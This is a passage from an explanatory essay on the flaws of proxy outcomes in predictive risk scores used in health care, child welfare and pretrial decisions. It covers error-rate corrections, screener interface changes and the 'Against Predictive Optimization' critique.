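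When the program had room for 10 percent of patients, more than half of the places went to the same patients under every set of weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues say that this lends confidence to the decision to prioritize them. The overlap shows that the decision doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice among these three targets. But all three depend on a patient seeing a doctor, so a sick person who rarely sees one may be left out under every set of weights.

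The weights express how much one harm matters compared with another, so no data set can supply the right ones. The same software can find the weights that select the most people from a group or those that select the fewest. I think officials who answer to the public should choose the weights, using a table that shows whom each set would select. If developers choose alone, a policy decision is hidden in the code.

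### Correcting for known errors

A developer who knows how often the proxy is wrong can correct for it. Let α be the share of people *without* the true outcome whom the records wrongly show as having it, and β the share of people *with* it whom the records miss. Then

recorded risk = (1 − β) × true risk + α × (1 − true risk)

which can be rearranged to

true risk = (recorded risk − α) / (1 − α − β)

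Suppose doctors miss 35 percent of patients with a disease and wrongly diagnose 5 percent of those without it. If 35 percent of a group have a diagnosis, the true rate of the disease in that group is (0.35 − 0.05) / 0.60, or 50 percent.

The error rates can depend on past decisions. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed the hospital data and found that cost's error rates differed by enrollment in the care management program. Among unenrolled patients, cost missed 39 percent of those in need and wrongly flagged 37 percent of the others. Among enrolled patients, it missed 13 percent and wrongly flagged 64 percent, perhaps because closer supervision costs money even when a patient is fairly healthy.

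The method therefore corrects for both problems at once. It weights untreated people to estimate risk without treatment, and it changes the penalty for a wrong prediction so that the average penalty on the flawed labels equals what it would be on the true labels.

Guerdan and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, for whom they knew the truth. The table shows how often each model, trained on 60,000 records, correctly predicted the outcome without treatment:

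| What the model corrects for | Records miss 40% of true cases | Records miss 20% and wrongly add 20% | Records wrongly add 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 55% | 47% |
| Past decisions only | 51% | 75% | 62% |
| Label errors only (trained on true labels) | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Both, with known error rates | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 69% | 67% | 65% |
| Nothing to correct (true outcomes without treatment) | 77% | 77% | 77% |

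With known error rates, the full correction came close to the best possible result. Perfect labels alone weren't enough, because the model still mixed treated and untreated people. With estimated error rates, the results were much less favorable. The full correction clearly beat the simpler one, which adjusts only for past decisions, when the records missed 40 percent of cases. It was slightly better than the simpler one when the records wrongly added 40 percent, and considerably worse when the errors were balanced. In two settings in between, the methods were about equal.

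To estimate the error rates, a developer needs outside knowledge about the true outcome. Because there are two unknown rates, two facts are enough if each adds something new:

- Some people have no risk at all. Whatever rate the records show for them must be α.
- Some people are certain to have the outcome. Whatever share of them the records miss must be β.
- The average true risk is known, for example from a survey that tested people for undiagnosed disease.

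The method makes wrong corrections when it relies on a false assumption. The researchers also tested it on data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, after deliberately adding errors to the records. With the correct error rates, it estimated the effect of insurance about as well as a model trained on the true labels. It did badly when the researchers assumed that some people were certain to get a new diagnosis, because even the person at highest risk had only about an 85 percent chance.

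Suppose, for example, that the records miss 20 percent of true cases and add no false ones. A person with a true risk of 85 percent then has a recorded risk of 68 percent. A developer who believes this person's true risk is 100 percent concludes that the records miss 32 percent of cases and raises everyone's estimated risk too much. Someone with a true risk of 40 percent gets an estimate of 47 percent. Guerdan and colleagues could detect the mistake because they had the true labels, which a hospital would not have.

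The method also assumes that error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision, which greatly limits its use in the cases where proxies have caused the most trouble. If the records miss the same share of cases in every group, the person with the highest recorded risk also has the highest true risk. The correction then changes the probabilities but not the order, so in the ideal case a program with room for 100 people would select the same 100 with or without it. The order goes wrong when errors differ between people, as they do when the police solve half of the assaults in one city and a quarter in another. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be unreasonable for the hospital data too, and suggest combining their method with others that allow different error rates for each group, though someone would then have to find out those rates.

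Knowing a proxy's error rate does not fix the proxy if it measures something other than the goal. A developer could learn exactly how often safe children are removed from their homes, and the model would still forecast the next two years when the screener wants to know whether a child is safe tonight.

### Changing what people see

An agency that can't change the model can still change what screeners see. It could name the predicted event next to the score, so that a screener reads "17 out of 20 for removal within two years" instead of "17". In the closest thing to a test of this, the Douglas County teams ignored the foster care percentages beside the score. But nobody compared them with teams who saw the score alone, so the percentages may still have prevented some misreadings.

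An agency could also show screeners separate scores for several outcomes, as Allegheny County has considered doing. The experiment that tied pay to one measure or several gives some reason to expect this to help, but screeners' pay doesn't depend on the scores, and several numbers take longer to read than one.

A third idea is to remind people what the model cannot see. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. They asked 664 people to predict the prices of houses in an unnamed American town. Everyone saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The researchers had hidden three of the facts from the model, including the number of full bathrooms and a rating of the materials. One group got no reminder, one was told about the hidden facts at the start, and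 one also saw them highlighted for every house. Participants practiced on 12 houses, learning the real price each time, and then predicted 12 more without feedback.

Experienced house hunters had tended to ignore the model, and one wrote that its predictions "did not help my own predictions at all". The constant reminders led them to start more often from the model's prediction and adjust it for what the model had missed.

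Their predictions did not become significantly more accurate. All three groups beat the model by an average of about $18,000 per house, and most people learned to use the hidden facts without help. A single reminder at the start made less experienced people *less* accurate. It may have prompted them to adjust the model's predictions before they knew how large the adjustment should be.

These participants had only eight facts to read and learned the right answer during practice. A hotline screener has a long family history to read and may never find out whether a child was in danger. Reminders could therefore matter more at a hotline, or people could adjust even more wildly. The model in the study also predicted the same thing the participants were trying to predict, a house price. Holstein and colleagues therefore tested whether people can fill in missing information, and their results don't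 show whether a reminder helps when the model predicts the wrong outcome.

The evidence for letting people override a score is better. In the Colorado trial, harm recorded by hospitals fell when teams could see a removal score and were free to ignore it. But no team in the trial had to follow the score, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from being free to ignore it.

### Deciding without a prediction

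Some critics think that these repairs miss the point. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, and their summary lists 47 examples, of which they studied eight closely. These include COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the hospital cost score, as well as systems from fields that this reference has not covered:

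| System | What its users care about | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate, used by colleges | Dropping out | Varies by college, for example enrollment until next fall |
| Upstart, used by lenders | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Velogica, used by life insurers | Insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy |

Wang and colleagues list seven flaws, including the mismatch between target and goal and the possibility that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. They report at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They conclude that such systems should be considered "illegitimate by default" unless the developer shows how a particular one avoids the flaws. They argue that civil society currently has to prove that a system does harm. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they write instead that the concerns cause predictive optimization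 to "fail on its own terms".

They also argue that developers can't repair the flaws without giving up what makes the approach attractive. Predictive optimization is attractive because it seems to take politics out of policy, since the decision rule is whatever best predicts a concrete outcome. The remedies above support this argument. Someone has to decide whether to trust the experts' agreement, how to weight the outcomes and which error rates to believe, and the prediction was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary. This is a serious problem for a vendor who sells objectivity, but less so for a county that only wants a useful summary of a family's records and is willing to defend its own judgments.

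Wang and colleagues illustrate their case with a fictional state that abolishes its minimum driving age of 16. Applicants must instead pass a driving test and have a low enough predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model partly on speeding violations. The state expects 15 percent fewer accidents among teenagers and 10 percent more teenage drivers. But the score depends on wealth and neighborhood, so some families move to improve it. Parents can't plan ahead, and teenagers who fail never learn why.

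The example also shows the argument's main weakness, because a minimum age is itself a proxy. It treats a careful 15-year-old as more dangerous than a reckless 17-year-old. People who decide without a score generally rely on proxies too. A judge without a risk score still reads a list of arrests, and a screener without a removal score still counts earlier referrals. Taking away the score leaves these other proxies in place, and they are often unwritten and vary from person to person. Researchers could find the flaw in the hospital's cost score because it applied the same rule to every patient. The same flaw would have been much harder to find in the hunches of hundreds of doctors.

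Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives are flawed. They describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and they discuss the complaint that official rules are crude and untested. They reply that agencies could test their rules, and that for many tasks a simple formula that people can calculate by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. But a simple formula doesn't solve the proxy problem. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, is a short list of points, and it still predicts arrests.

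A rule has other advantages. Everyone knows what a minimum driving age requires, nobody can be refused because of where they live, and every teenager who waits will qualify. A state could reasonably accept a cruder proxy in exchange for these advantages. If help is cheap, an agency may not need to rank people at all. For example, a court can text a reminder to every defendant without predicting who will miss a hearing.

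Another defense of prediction is that some decisions need nothing more. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Other researchers had argued that many policy problems are like this, but Wang and colleagues found no case in their review where a forecast was enough to choose the best action. This is consistent with the examples of the asthmatic pneumonia patients and the child whom a caseworker already visits every week, where the question is what the intervention would change. Liu and colleagues likewise treat the step from prediction to intervention as a separate problem.

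I think Wang and colleagues are right to put the burden of proof on developers, but a mismatch alone shouldn't decide the matter. Developers should have to show that people make better decisions with the score than without it, judged by an outcome that is close to the goal and that the agency doesn't produce itself. The Colorado score would come close to meeting this standard, even though it predicts removal and has every mismatch that comes with that target. The Public Safety Assessment would not have met it in Dane County, where the trial found no significant improvement in any outcome.

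Such evidence doesn't exist before a system is first used. Wang and colleagues would not let a developer go ahead without good answers. A defender of prediction can answer that nobody tested the current practice either, so keeping it also puts people at risk. A small randomized trial seems the best way to get the evidence, provided staff can ignore the score and the agency agrees in advance to drop the system if it doesn't help.
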